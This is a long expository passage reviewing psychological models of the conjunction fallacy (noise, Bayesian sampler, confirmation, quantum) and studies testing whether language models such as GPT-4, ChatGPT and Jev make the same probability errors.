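The person's underlying beliefs (0.05 and 0.04) obey the conjunction rule, but their average answers break it. If the other conjunct had a true probability of 0.06, its average estimate would be 0.148, also below the conjunction's 0.178. The model can therefore produce double errors in averages, which the 2011 quantum model rules out.

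If the noise were 0.10 for both judgements, the conjunction would average 0.132 and the order would be correct. Individual answers would still vary around these averages, so some people would make the error, but never more than half. Costello and Watts's original version had this limit because it had no extra noise. They argued that misunderstandings inflate the 80% error rates on the Linda problem, and that better-controlled experiments find rates between 10% and 50%. The extra noise removes the 50% limit but adds another adjustable parameter.

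Both versions predict the most errors when one event is unlikely and the other likely, as in the Linda problem. If nearly every woman like Linda is a feminist, then nearly every bank teller among them is a feminist bank teller, and a little noise can reverse the order of the two estimates.

The model doesn't explain the results as well when the problem leaves out the sketch of Linda, a version in which almost everyone followed the rule. Suppose that without the sketch only 1 of the 5 bank tellers is a feminist. The same noise rates then give the conjunction an average of 0.157, still above the 0.140 for "bank teller". Lowering the rate for conjunctions to 0.13 reduces their average to 0.137, but the two averages are then so close that nearly half of the answers would still be errors. These numbers are invented, and people may take more care when they see both statements together. Still, it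 isn't easy to find a noise rate that produces many errors with the sketch and almost none without it.

### Sums that cancel the noise

Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from adding and subtracting people's estimates. In probability theory, each of the sums below equals zero for any two events. The last column gives the average the model predicts when the noise is the same for every judgement.

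| Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2d |

The predictions follow from the formula (1 − 2d)P + d. In each sum, the terms containing P add up to (1 − 2d) times zero, leaving one d for each estimate added minus one d for each estimate subtracted. The first sum adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the noise cancels. If people judged probabilities by resemblance or some other rule of thumb, there would be no reason for their errors to cancel in that sum but not in the others.

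The same reasoning explains two older findings. People's estimates for an event and its negation add up to about 1 on average, as probability theory requires. But when an event is divided into several mutually exclusive parts, the estimates for the parts usually add up to more than the estimate for the whole. The model predicts an excess of d for two parts, 2d for three, and so on.

Costello and Watts tested the sums on the answers of 83 Dublin students who had estimated the chance of different kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland. The students judged 12 pairs, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a scale from 0 to 100. They made conjunction errors in 49% of cases, yet the first sum averaged only 0.66 points. In a second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs, it averaged −3.90, while another sum in which the noise should cancel averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pool the two to get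 −0.01, which makes the fit look better than it was, though the later version of the model allows small deviations like these. The other sums matched the predictions. Four that should equal d had similar averages, and two that should equal 2d averaged about twice as much.

Costello and Watts also used these sums to estimate each student's noise rate, and found that students with more noise made more conjunction errors (a correlation of 0.57). This counts against a rival model in which people average the two probabilities, because in that model noise makes errors less frequent. But a student who gives high estimates for conjunctions will have both a higher estimated noise rate and more conjunction errors, so part of the correlation comes from how the two are measured.

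A more basic limitation is that someone who answered 50 to every question would get 0, 50 and 100 for the three sums in the table, which is the pattern the model predicts. The results therefore show that something pulls people's answers towards the middle of the scale, but not that the cause is faulty counting.

### Too few examples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people move their probability estimates towards the middle of the scale, not necessarily consciously, to correct for small samples. People can think of only a few examples, and the proportion of those examples in which an event occurs is often extreme. Someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut shy, a hit, should not conclude that they will always hit.

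In their model, a person starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which probabilities they expect before they think of any examples. Zhu and colleagues use a symmetrical distribution written Beta(b, b), in which a larger b means a stronger expectation that the probability is near 0.5. The person then thinks of N examples, S of which contain the event. Bayes's rule, the standard method of updating beliefs on evidence, turns the prior into Beta(b + S, b + N − S). The mean of such a distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so the estimate is

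(S + b) / (N + 2b)

This is the same as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample. With b = 1, a sample of one success and no failures gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1.

On average S is N × P, so the average estimate is

N / (N + 2b) × P + b / (N + 2b)

If d stands for b / (N + 2b), this becomes (1 − 2d)P + d, the formula of the noise model.

Conjunctions take longer to check, so Zhu and colleagues assume that people think of fewer examples for them. Suppose b is 1 and someone thinks of eight women when judging "bank teller" but only five when judging "feminist bank teller". If none of the women fits either description, the estimates are 1/10 and 1/7, so the conjunction gets the higher probability. If the true probabilities are 0.05 and 0.04, the estimates average 0.140 and 0.171. The prior pulls estimates towards 0.5, and it has more influence when the sample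 is smaller.

The error is a by-product of faulty memory in the noise model and of a sensible correction in the Bayesian sampler. This correction makes single estimates more accurate on average but leaves them inconsistent with one another.

Conjunction errors alone can't distinguish the noise model from the sampler, because both can give the same averages. Zhu and colleagues therefore turned to conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, people can miscount both the icy days and the frosty ones, while in the sampler they think only of icy days and estimate the chance of frost like any other probability. As a result, the noise model requires four particular combinations of single and conditional probabilities to average zero. The sampler predicts that these combinations will be positive for rare events that usually occur together and negative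 for common ones.

In Zhu and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people judged "icy" and "frosty", which are rare in England, and "normal" and "typical", which are common. Seven of the eight values differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related kinds of weather, most values were close to zero and did not distinguish between the models. The sampler fitted people's average answers better than the noise model for 40 of the 59 people in the first experiment and 52 of the 84 in the second. However, when Zhu and colleagues fitted the full spread of each person's answers, the sampler did better only if they assumed samples of at most about 17 examples. With larger samples, the models did equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model did better in the second.

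The choice between the models therefore depends partly on how many examples people think of. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* describes a way to estimate this number from how much a person's repeated answers vary, since answers based on fewer examples vary more.

### Support instead of probability

Noise and small samples affect all conjunctions regardless of content, but Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) think the content matters more. On their account, people who judge a conjunction respond to how strongly the description supports the added statement, not to how probable that statement is. This support is called inductive confirmation. Evidence confirms a statement if it makes the statement more probable than before.

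Their example is a Linda who owns black shoes. Almost all women own black shoes, so this is more probable than her being a feminist. But the sketch does nothing to raise its probability, so few people should think "a bank teller who owns black shoes" more probable than "a bank teller". The sketch does support her being a feminist, even if she is a bank teller:

P(feminist | sketch and bank teller) > P(feminist | bank teller)

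Both sides are ordinary probabilities. Someone with coherent beliefs about Linda could still make the error by judging how strongly her description supports each statement instead of how probable each statement is.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested this by combining the same statement with two different additions, one better supported by the evidence and the other more probable. In one example, participants were told that a person had a degree in violin. The shared statement was that this person was a mountain climber, and the addition was either that they gave music lessons or that they owned an umbrella. Participants rated owning an umbrella as more probable and giving music lessons as better supported by the degree, and they made more conjunction errors with the music lessons. The same thing happened without any description, when the statements were about an American who was overweight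 or owned an umbrella, where being American was the evidence for being overweight.

This is awkward for the noise model, which predicts the opposite. If almost everyone owns an umbrella, someone is almost as likely to be a climber with an umbrella as to be a climber, so under the model errors should be very common. Costello and colleagues reply that the noise model can reproduce the results at some noise rates, but they admit this is not very convincing without a theoretical reason to choose those rates.

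Tentori, Crupi and Russo also argued that their results refuted the quantum account. In *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015) replied that this argument applied only to the two-dimensional version of the account. They built a four-dimensional model in which "bank teller" and "owns black shoes" are compatible, because everyone is familiar with people who have both jobs and shoes, but "bank teller" and "feminist" are incompatible. The model gives a probability of 0.07 to "bank teller", 0.06 to "bank teller with black shoes" and 0.29 to "feminist bank teller", so it produces the fallacy only for "feminist bank teller", as Tentori, Crupi and Russo expect. Similar models put the probabilities in the right order for the other stories.

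Busemeyer and colleagues concede that their settings are somewhat arbitrary and that they show only that the quantum account is consistent with the results. Some settings are also hard to believe. In the violin model, for example, a climber with a violin degree has only a 9% chance of giving music lessons. Someone must also decide which questions are compatible in the model, whereas Tentori, Crupi and Russo measured support by asking people about it.

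The effect of question order is better evidence against the confirmation account. On that account, someone who rates "bank teller" and then sees "feminist" added should notice how well the sketch supports the addition, and so make the error. Yet in the experiment on the order of ratings, people who judged the unlikely event first made fewer errors, though perhaps only because they noticed the conjunction rule. Busemeyer and colleagues also point out that errors largely disappear when experimenters lay out the combinations of events in a table, although this would not obviously change how well the evidence supports each statement.

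The confirmation account is narrower than its rivals because it doesn't predict what probability someone will give, but it identifies which added details lead people to commit the fallacy better than the noise model does. Both accounts could be partly right. Noise or small samples could pull estimates towards the middle of the scale, while how strongly the evidence supports an added detail could affect which examples come to mind.

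### Testing noise against the quantum account

The quantum account allows frequent conjunction errors only for incompatible questions. Costello and colleagues thought that questions about Irish weather should be compatible, since people in Ireland have plenty of experience of days that are both cloudy and cold. They went back to the 83 students' answers and found many errors all the same. Four of the 12 pairs show the range:

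| A | B | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Windy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 40% |
| Sunny | Frosty | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 49% |
| Cold | Thundery | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Cloudy | Sleety | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 66% |

Costello and colleagues tested whether the questions were compatible by comparing students who thought A more probable with students who thought B more probable. On the quantum account, the two groups start from different events, so their estimates for the conjunction should differ if the questions are incompatible. The estimates differed clearly for only one pair, "sunny and sleety", which had the lowest error rate (37%). Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the test is indirect, and with so few students it could have missed smaller differences.

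They also argue that the sums refute the quantum model whether or not the questions are compatible. Under the model, some sums should be zero and others should have opposite signs, but in the weather data they were all positive. This argument assumes that people consider the two events in the same order in every judgement, but the order can change if they start with whichever event is more likely. In the earlier two-dimensional example of Linda, starting with the more likely event makes P(feminist and teller) + P(not feminist and teller) − P(teller) equal to 0.28, and none of the other sums is negative. Positive sums are therefore not enough to refute the quantum model on the weather questions.

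Conjunctions of a cause and its effect provide a cleaner test between the quantum and noise models. In the quantum model, people consider the cause first, so they may rate the conjunction as more probable than the effect but not as more probable than the cause. In the noise model, it makes no difference which event is the cause.

Costello and colleagues gave 19 students five cause-and-effect pairs of future events, such as a rise in Irish cigarette taxes in October 2014 and a fall in smoking in 2015. The students estimated the probability of each event, its negation and all four conjunctions. They rated a conjunction as more probable than the cause (or its absence) in 33.7% of comparisons, and as more probable than the effect (or its absence) in 29.7%. Occasional slips can't explain one case, in which 89% of the students thought "Dublin Bus does not raise its fares and passenger numbers increase"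 was more probable than "Dublin Bus does not raise its fares".

The students' estimates for the four combinations also conflicted with the quantum model. They added up to 1.63 on average, but the model's probabilities must add up to 1 if people always consider taxes first.

In another experiment, American volunteers recruited online ranked statements about six characters. For Jerry, a 60-year-old electrician, the cause was having won 10 million dollars in the lottery and the effect was retiring within five years. Costello and colleagues analysed answers from the 85 people who passed an attention test. These people ranked the conjunction above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13% of the time. In cases where they called the first event a strong cause of the second, both rates were 17%. Rates this low could reflect carelessness, which the quantum model also allows for, so the students'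 estimates are stronger evidence.

These results refute the 2011 quantum model, but not the newer quantum sequential sampler, which includes a noisy response stage. However, if noise in the response explains why the estimates add up to more than 1, it may also explain the conjunction errors.

The noise model also has difficulties. The second weather experiment implies an average noise rate of about 0.25, meaning that people miscount one example in four. Costello and colleagues think this is too high and note that the most common value was about 0.1. But their formula predicts averages, so the average is the right number to compare. They also simulated people with coherent beliefs and plausible amounts of noise. The simulated error rates came within about 7 percentage points of the real ones, but the average for these sums was only 0.19.

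The noise model also doesn't explain why question order affects people's answers, because it treats each judgement as a separate count. The quantum account's best evidence comes from these order effects. It predicts that the share of people who answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other will be the same whichever question comes first. Busemeyer and colleagues report that this prediction, called the QQ equality, held across 70 national surveys. The noise model could still be right about conjunctions even if something else causes the order effects.

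### The first tests on language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether language models make the same kinds of error. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. All four are now several generations old, and researchers have since measured the coherence of much newer models.

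The questions concerned 24 pairs of events in 2025. Half were about English weather, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece each having left the European Union. For each pair, the models stated probabilities for A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". Zhu and Griffiths asked every question at a temperature setting of 0, where the model picks the most probable token, and five times at a setting of 1, where it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

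The sums followed the human pattern in all four models. They were furthest from zero when two more estimates were added than subtracted, and closest when equal numbers were added and subtracted. Within each family, the larger model was more coherent on average, but no model was fully coherent. Raising the temperature made the answers only slightly less coherent, so most of the incoherence can't have come from the random choice of tokens.

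When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the answers varied most if their average was near 0.5 and least if it was near 0 or 1. People show the same pattern. The Bayesian sampler predicts it, because the variance of its estimates is

N / (N + 2b)² × P(1 − P)

which is largest when P is 0.5. This is weak evidence for the sampler, however. Answers with an average close to 0 or 1 can't vary much on a scale that ends there, whatever produces them.

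Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't separate the sampler from the noise model, but they prefer the sampler because of how language models learn. Their argument rests on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti about observations whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of the same coin. Predicting the next toss from the earlier ones is equivalent to working out how biased the coin is and then predicting from that. In symbols,

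p(next | earlier) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | earlier) dθ

where θ is the coin's unknown bias and the integral averages over all its possible values. Zhu and Griffiths apply this to a language model by treating the prompt as the earlier observations, the probability of the event as θ, and the number the model writes as the next observation. A model trained to predict the next token would then be doing Bayesian inference about the event without anyone having programmed it to. If the model writes its most probable value of θ, and this is close to the average value, its answer has the same form as an estimate from the Bayesian sampler.

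This account is weakest in assuming that order doesn't matter. "The flood caused the earthquake" and "the earthquake caused the flood" contain the same words but mean different things. Zhu and Griffiths accept that the condition may not strictly hold for tokens and suggest that it may work as an approximation at the level of meaning. Even then, nothing in the prompt corresponds to the N examples that the sampler needs, because a question about floods doesn't supply a sample of years with and without floods.

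The sums also measure general incoherence rather than conjunction errors specifically. A model whose answers are all pulled equally towards 0.5 would produce the human pattern of sums but still give every conjunction a lower average estimate than either of its conjuncts. A conjunction's average estimate can exceed a conjunct's only if the pull is stronger for conjunctions or something about the added event raises the estimate.

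## Do language models inherit the human error or react to wording?

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they may have picked up people's mistakes. On this view, models make conjunction errors on the same problems as people and for much the same reason. Human writing links women like Linda with feminism, and this link affects the answer more than the conjunction rule does. The rival view is that models react to the wording of a question, so their answers depend on whether it resembles a famous puzzle, what the character is called or which option comes first.

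Most of the evidence on whether language models inherit the human error or react to wording comes from forced choices between a conjunction and one of its conjuncts. The sums that Zhu and Griffiths calculated measure incoherence in general, so they can't settle the question.

### Signs of inheritance

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) reports an early test of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 12 classic psychology problems. On the Linda problem, GPT-3 chose the conjunction, as most people do. Six of its 12 answers were correct, and the other six were mistakes that people commonly make.

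Small changes to the problems produced stranger mistakes. One problem states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and the other 85% are green. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. They also warn that GPT-3's training text may have included the classic problems, which makes its answer about Linda hard to interpret. Articles about Linda usually give both the popular answer and the correct one, and a model trained on them could repeat either.

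A new problem avoids this difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who is reading in the corner of a café. They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 20 people whether she was more likely to be "an artist" or "an artist who likes to read". ChatGPT chose the conjunction in 18 of 20 separate chats, and 10 of the 20 people chose it. Both ChatGPT and the people who made the error justified it by saying that the details fitted an artist who likes to read.

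Psychologists often attribute such errors to mental processes that a language model presumably lacks, such as a wish to save effort. Suri and colleagues think that if ChatGPT makes the errors anyway, patterns in language may be enough to produce them, perhaps even in people. But they accept that the causes could differ between people and the model, or that the model may have formed abstract concepts of its own.

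The café problem is weak evidence on this question. Someone reading in a café very probably likes to read, so the two options are almost equally likely, and a slight bias could decide the model's choice. The conjunction was also the second option in the prompt, so a model biased toward second options would have given the same answers. Suri and colleagues report swapping the options only in an unrelated experiment.

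Another way to test for inheritance is to check when in training a bias appears. A model first learns to predict ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Most developers then add instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, and many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. If models learn human biases from human writing, those biases should come from pretraining.

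At first, the later stages of training looked more important. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three human biases, none of them the conjunction error, were mostly stronger in models that had gone through instruction tuning, with or without reinforcement learning. One was the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that pays more on average. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest possible human-like bias, the original GPT-3 scored 0.00, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had reinforcement learning scored 0.67. The OpenAI versions may have differed in other ways too, but Mistral's open model rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning alone.

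A later experiment suggests that instruction tuning mostly brings out tendencies a model already has from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did.

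These experiments trace the biases to pretraining, but not necessarily to biases in what people wrote. For two of the biases, including the certainty effect, most models built on T5 leaned the same way as people and most models built on OLMo leaned the opposite way, although both had learned from human text. A habit of choosing the first option could also come from pretraining, so the experiments don't rule out that models react to wording.

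### Remembering Linda

When Suri and colleagues began their work, ChatGPT consistently failed the Linda problem. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have used human feedback to correct the error. One before-and-after comparison can't confirm this, but the episode is a good reason not to judge a model by its answer to a famous problem.

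*What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal test in which Linda was renamed Marta and made two years older. ChatGPT still wasn't fooled and, in reply to a follow-up question, explained the problem with textbook accuracy. The paper leaves open whether ChatGPT was reasoning or had only learned that the usual human answer to this question is wrong.

Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, wrote a new problem with the same logic as the Linda problem. Mary is a smart 22-year-old who studies natural sciences, eats no meat, loves jogging and has three dogs. The options are that she is a waitress, or that she is a waitress and active in the environmental cause. In April 2024, they gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each problem 68 times, with the options in random order. ChatGPT answered the Linda problem correctly 98.5% of the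 time and the Mary problem 42.6% of the time. Gemini's accuracy fell from 92.6% on Linda to 58.8% on Mary.

Gemini did better on Mary than its score suggests. Peruchini and Teixeira classed another 32.4% of its answers as inconclusive, a category that includes answers calling the two options equally probable, which doesn't break the conjunction rule. Only about 9% of Gemini's answers were plainly wrong, so most of its drop in accuracy did not come from a rise in conjunction errors.

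*Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) found a similar pattern in sets of 100 trials. Models avoided the error when a problem had the familiar structure of the Linda problem, but made it when the structure and phrasing changed. Familiarity may also hurt performance. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description now contains the answer, and neither option is a conjunction. Even so, the paper cites the response of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium".

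Memory of the Linda problem explains why models do well on it, but not why ChatGPT did so badly on the Mary problem. Inheriting the human error could explain that failure, since environmental activism fits Mary's description as feminism fits Linda's. The same model might therefore recognise the famous problem and make the human error on an unfamiliar one.

### Changing names and details

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tried to separate reasoning from reactions to particular words. They generated hundreds of conjunction problems, changed one feature at a time and counted the pairs in which a model got only one version right. If the change made no difference, the model should get only the original right about as often as only the changed version.

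In many of the problems, the model judges which continuation of a short story is more likely. For example, Michelle is extremely hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The question is whether she is more likely to buy food at the grocery store, or to buy food at the grocery store because she found nothing to eat at home. In one test, the researchers changed the second option so that it ended with a detail unrelated to the story.

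Another test kept the problem the same but began the prompt with a worked example, either the Linda problem or a version of it about someone called Bob. The table gives results for four of the nine models when they were not told to reason step by step.

| Model | Wrong only with fitting detail | Wrong only with irrelevant detail | Wrong only after Bob example | Wrong only after Linda example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
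| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 | 110 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 | 157 | 73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 321 | 10 | 253 | 18 |

The first test used 400 pairs and the second used 500. Jiang and colleagues regard both results as signs of "token bias", their name for a model's dependence on words that don't affect the logic. But the two results suggest different answers to whether models inherit the human error. The first test shows models making the error where people make it, since people also make more errors when the added detail fits the description, as Tentori, Crupi and Russo found with the violinist who might give music lessons or own an umbrella.

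However, it may exaggerate the likeness. An irrelevant ending can be so odd that the conjunction becomes far less probable than the event alone, and then even rough estimates of the two probabilities rank them correctly. The noise model also predicts fewer errors in that case, without appealing to resemblance.

The Bob result is harder to explain as an inherited human error. Both solved examples illustrate the same lesson, and nothing in the research on people suggests that the name should matter so much. "Linda" probably appeared next to the correct answer many times in the training data, so the name may have worked as a cue. The name made no difference when GPT-4o answered directly, but it did when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (64 pairs against 22).

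Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of celebrity names. One question asks whether the first show of Taylor Swift's next tour is more likely to be a flop, or to be a flop although the tour eventually sells over a million tickets. Replacing Swift with "Lauren" tended to reduce errors, but the difference was statistically significant in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt. The famous name is more than a superficial feature here, because it makes the million tickets more believable, just as Linda's student politics make her feminism more believable.

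Other work also suggests that the content of the problem contributes to the error. In *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) examine whether models judge likelihood by resemblance to a typical example, and suggest that models may have acquired such biases from training data. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that models give better answers when meaningless strings replace the words that trigger a bias. Similarly, when Tversky and Kahneman removed the sketch of Linda, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

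### The Jev study

A more recent experiment tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. A program sends it a situation and the options, and Jev returns a probability for each and chooses the most probable one. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after a psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev between 30 September and 5 October 2026 on an original conjunction problem from the psychological literature and an edited version of it. Both versions ask whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered each version 500 times, with the options reversed half the time.

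| Version | Position of correct option | Correct answers | Mean probability given to correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First | 250 of 250 | 93.60% |
| Original | Second | 250 of 250 | 86.51% |
| Edited | First | 0 of 250 | 2.85% |
| Edited | Second | 0 of 250 | 2.20% |

Jev also returns a confidence score. For two options, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the higher probability, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 when one option has all the probability. On the edited problem, Jev's mean confidence was about 0.95, although every answer was wrong. TypeSafe trains Jev's probabilities to be calibrated, but that doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct.

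The two probabilities always add up to 1, even though the statements overlap, so they measure only how strongly Jev prefers one answer to the other, not how likely each statement is to be true. As with any forced choice, they can't show the size of a conjunction error.

Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 new scenarios that differed in subject, language, wording, grammatical quality and the plausibility of the added event. Jev answered each one 500 times, and 54% of the 15,000 responses were wrong. It got nine scenarios wrong every time and eleven right every time.

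The number of responses makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Jev always returns the option with the higher probability, so a slight but steady preference is enough to produce the same answer 500 times. The useful sample is the 30 scenarios, which Imperatrice and colleagues designed to vary rather than to represent the questions people usually ask. A different mix of scenarios could have given a very different error rate.

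The contrast between the original and edited problems suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, as Imperatrice and colleagues point out. Some of their other results count against that explanation. Jev could hardly have memorised the eleven new scenarios on which it was always right. It was also right in all 500 attempts at each of three puzzles adapted from another well-known type, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind.

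The order of the options also affected accuracy. Jev was right 39.8% of the time when the conjunction came first and 52.3% when it came second. Jev chose the same option every time in 20 scenarios, so the whole difference comes from the other ten, where accuracy works out to about 9% with the conjunction first and 47% with it second. In two of them, reversing the options moved Jev from always wrong to always right.

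Jev's preference for the first option here resembles that of some general models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three of them chose the first option in 77–79% of responses to multiple-choice opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. But another of Jev's tasks showed the opposite effect. It offered two equally costly programmes, one that removed a risk completely and one that prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it came second but in only 65.6% when it came first, so a simple preference for one position can't explain both results.

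Jev isn't representative of language models in general. It has to choose one of the listed options without writing out any reasoning, whereas a general model can state the conjunction rule and apply it before answering, or reply that the options are equally likely. Current general models also seem to make far fewer errors. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five of them broke the rule only 0–10% of the time, although on different problems. The Jev study is more useful as evidence that testing a model on one problem isn't enough, because anyone who had tried only the original problem would have concluded that Jev follows the conjunction rule.

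### What each view predicts for a new problem

If models inherited the human error, they should tend to fail conjunction problems that weren't in their training data when the added detail fits the description, and succeed when it doesn't. Most models should also fail the problems that most people fail. Changing the character's name or the order of the options should affect models no more than it affects people.

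If models react to wording, a problem that resembles the Linda problem should be easy for them and a disguised version harder, even if people find the two equally difficult. Human error rates would then be a poor guide to which problems a model gets wrong.

The evidence supports part of each view. Inheritance better explains the effect of a fitting detail and the results on the café and Mary problems, while reactions to wording better explain the success on Linda, the Bob result and the effects of option order. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way to combine the two views. It argues that models have both a rule-based and a resemblance-based way of judging probability. The wording of a prompt could then affect which one a model uses. This is plausible, but it doesn't predict much until we know which wordings lead to which method, and according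 to the paper, prompts that reliably trigger the rule are hard to identify.

Some results don't fit either view. GPT-4o made hundreds of errors on the stories with fitting details, but almost none after three worked examples. A deeply learned human bias should be harder to remove, since more than a third of Tversky and Kahneman's statistically trained students still made the error when rating the two statements about Linda. But a model that only matched surface features shouldn't have been able to apply what the examples showed to hundreds of different stories. It seems that GPT-4o had already learned the rule but needed prompting to use it.

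It is also unclear why the name in the example affected GPT-4o only when it reasoned step by step, since writing out the reasoning should help a model apply the rule whatever the source of its errors.

Neither view explains why nine of Jev's scenarios always produced errors and eleven never did. Inheritance would explain it if people made most of their errors on the same nine, but Imperatrice and colleagues gave the scenarios only to Jev. For wording to explain it, some feature of the wording would have to separate the two groups, and no one has found one.

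## How often current models make the error, and how much of it persists

A model may rate a conjunction above one of its conjuncts because it is biased, or because random variation put its two answers in the wrong order. Averaging repeated answers reduces random variation but leaves the bias in place. A user who knew the direction and size of the bias could correct for it.

### What would count as a stable bias

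A bias towards conjunction errors is stable if models still overestimate conjunctions relative to their conjuncts when a problem is reworded, and if this recurs across problems and models. Repeating one question can't establish this. In the tests by Imperatrice and colleagues, for example, Jev was always right on one problem and always wrong on an edited version of it.

Random variation, in this sense, averages out to zero, but the miscounting that Costello and Watts propose for people raises the average estimate of any unlikely event. A model that miscounted in the same way could have a stable bias even though each error was random.

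*OptimismBench* found a nearly stable bias, though it concerns complementarity rather than conjunctions. The study tested 16 models on 60 everyday scenarios. For a student preparing for an exam, for example, separate prompts asked how likely the student was to pass and how likely the student was not to pass. On average, the two answers added up to 4 to 17 points more than 100% for 14 of the models, but 5 points less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 points less for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

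Changing the instructions or the temperature did not change the direction of the bias in the models chosen for these checks. Translation also made little difference, as a model's total typically varied by 1.5 points between languages, compared with 7.2 points between models. The bias therefore persists across wordings and scenarios, but its direction depends on the model.

*OptimismBench* treats a total above 100% for the probabilities of success and failure as a sign of optimism, but the total doesn't show which estimate is too high. GPT-5.4-mini's estimates averaged 57% for success and 56% for failure, which the paper itself describes as inflating both. The bias disappeared in scenarios that stated the probability outright.

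### What random variation does to a count of errors

Suppose a model's answers average 20% for a flood and 18% for a flood and an earthquake. These averages obey the conjunction rule. Suppose also that each answer varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between the two answers then averages 2 points and has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07 points. If the variation follows a normal curve, the chance of getting the answers in the wrong order is

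Φ(−2 / 7.07) = Φ(−0.28) = 0.39

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. The model would appear to commit the conjunction fallacy 39% of the time without any bias at all.

| Average for "flood" | Average for "flood and earthquake" | Standard deviation of each answer | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 5 points | 39% |
| 20% | 18% | 2 points | 24% |
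| 20% | 18% | 1 point | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | 5 points | 8% |
| 60% | 30% | 5 points | almost none |

Averaging 25 answers to each question would cut the standard deviation from 5 points to 1, and the error rate from 39% to 8%.

A low error count can be just as misleading. Suppose the correct probability of the conjunction in the last row is 10%, so that the model overestimates it by 20 points every time. The model would still make almost no conjunction errors, because it gives the conjunct a much higher probability. Error rates therefore depend heavily on which problems a researcher chooses. When the added detail fits very well, as in the problem about the reader in the café, the two probabilities are close together, and small variations are enough to reverse their order.

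### Error rates in OptimismBench

*OptimismBench* includes a separate set of conjunction problems, which five models answered in English and three of them in nine other languages as well.

| Model | Errors in English | Average over ten languages | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 2% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8.5% | 5–15% |
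| Mistral Large | 10% | – | – |

These percentages come from few problems. The paper mentions 50 items in one place and 10 sets in another, which fits five questions per set. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 comparisons per rate, perhaps of one conjunction with its two conjuncts in each set. If so, Haiku made one error in English and Mistral Large made two. A model that broke the rule in 14% of such comparisons would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 20.

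The translations only add more answers to the same problems. Even so, Haiku's rate was higher than Sonnet's in all ten languages, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The rates are low enough to rule out an error rate close to the 80–90% found in people on the Linda problem, at least for problems of this kind.

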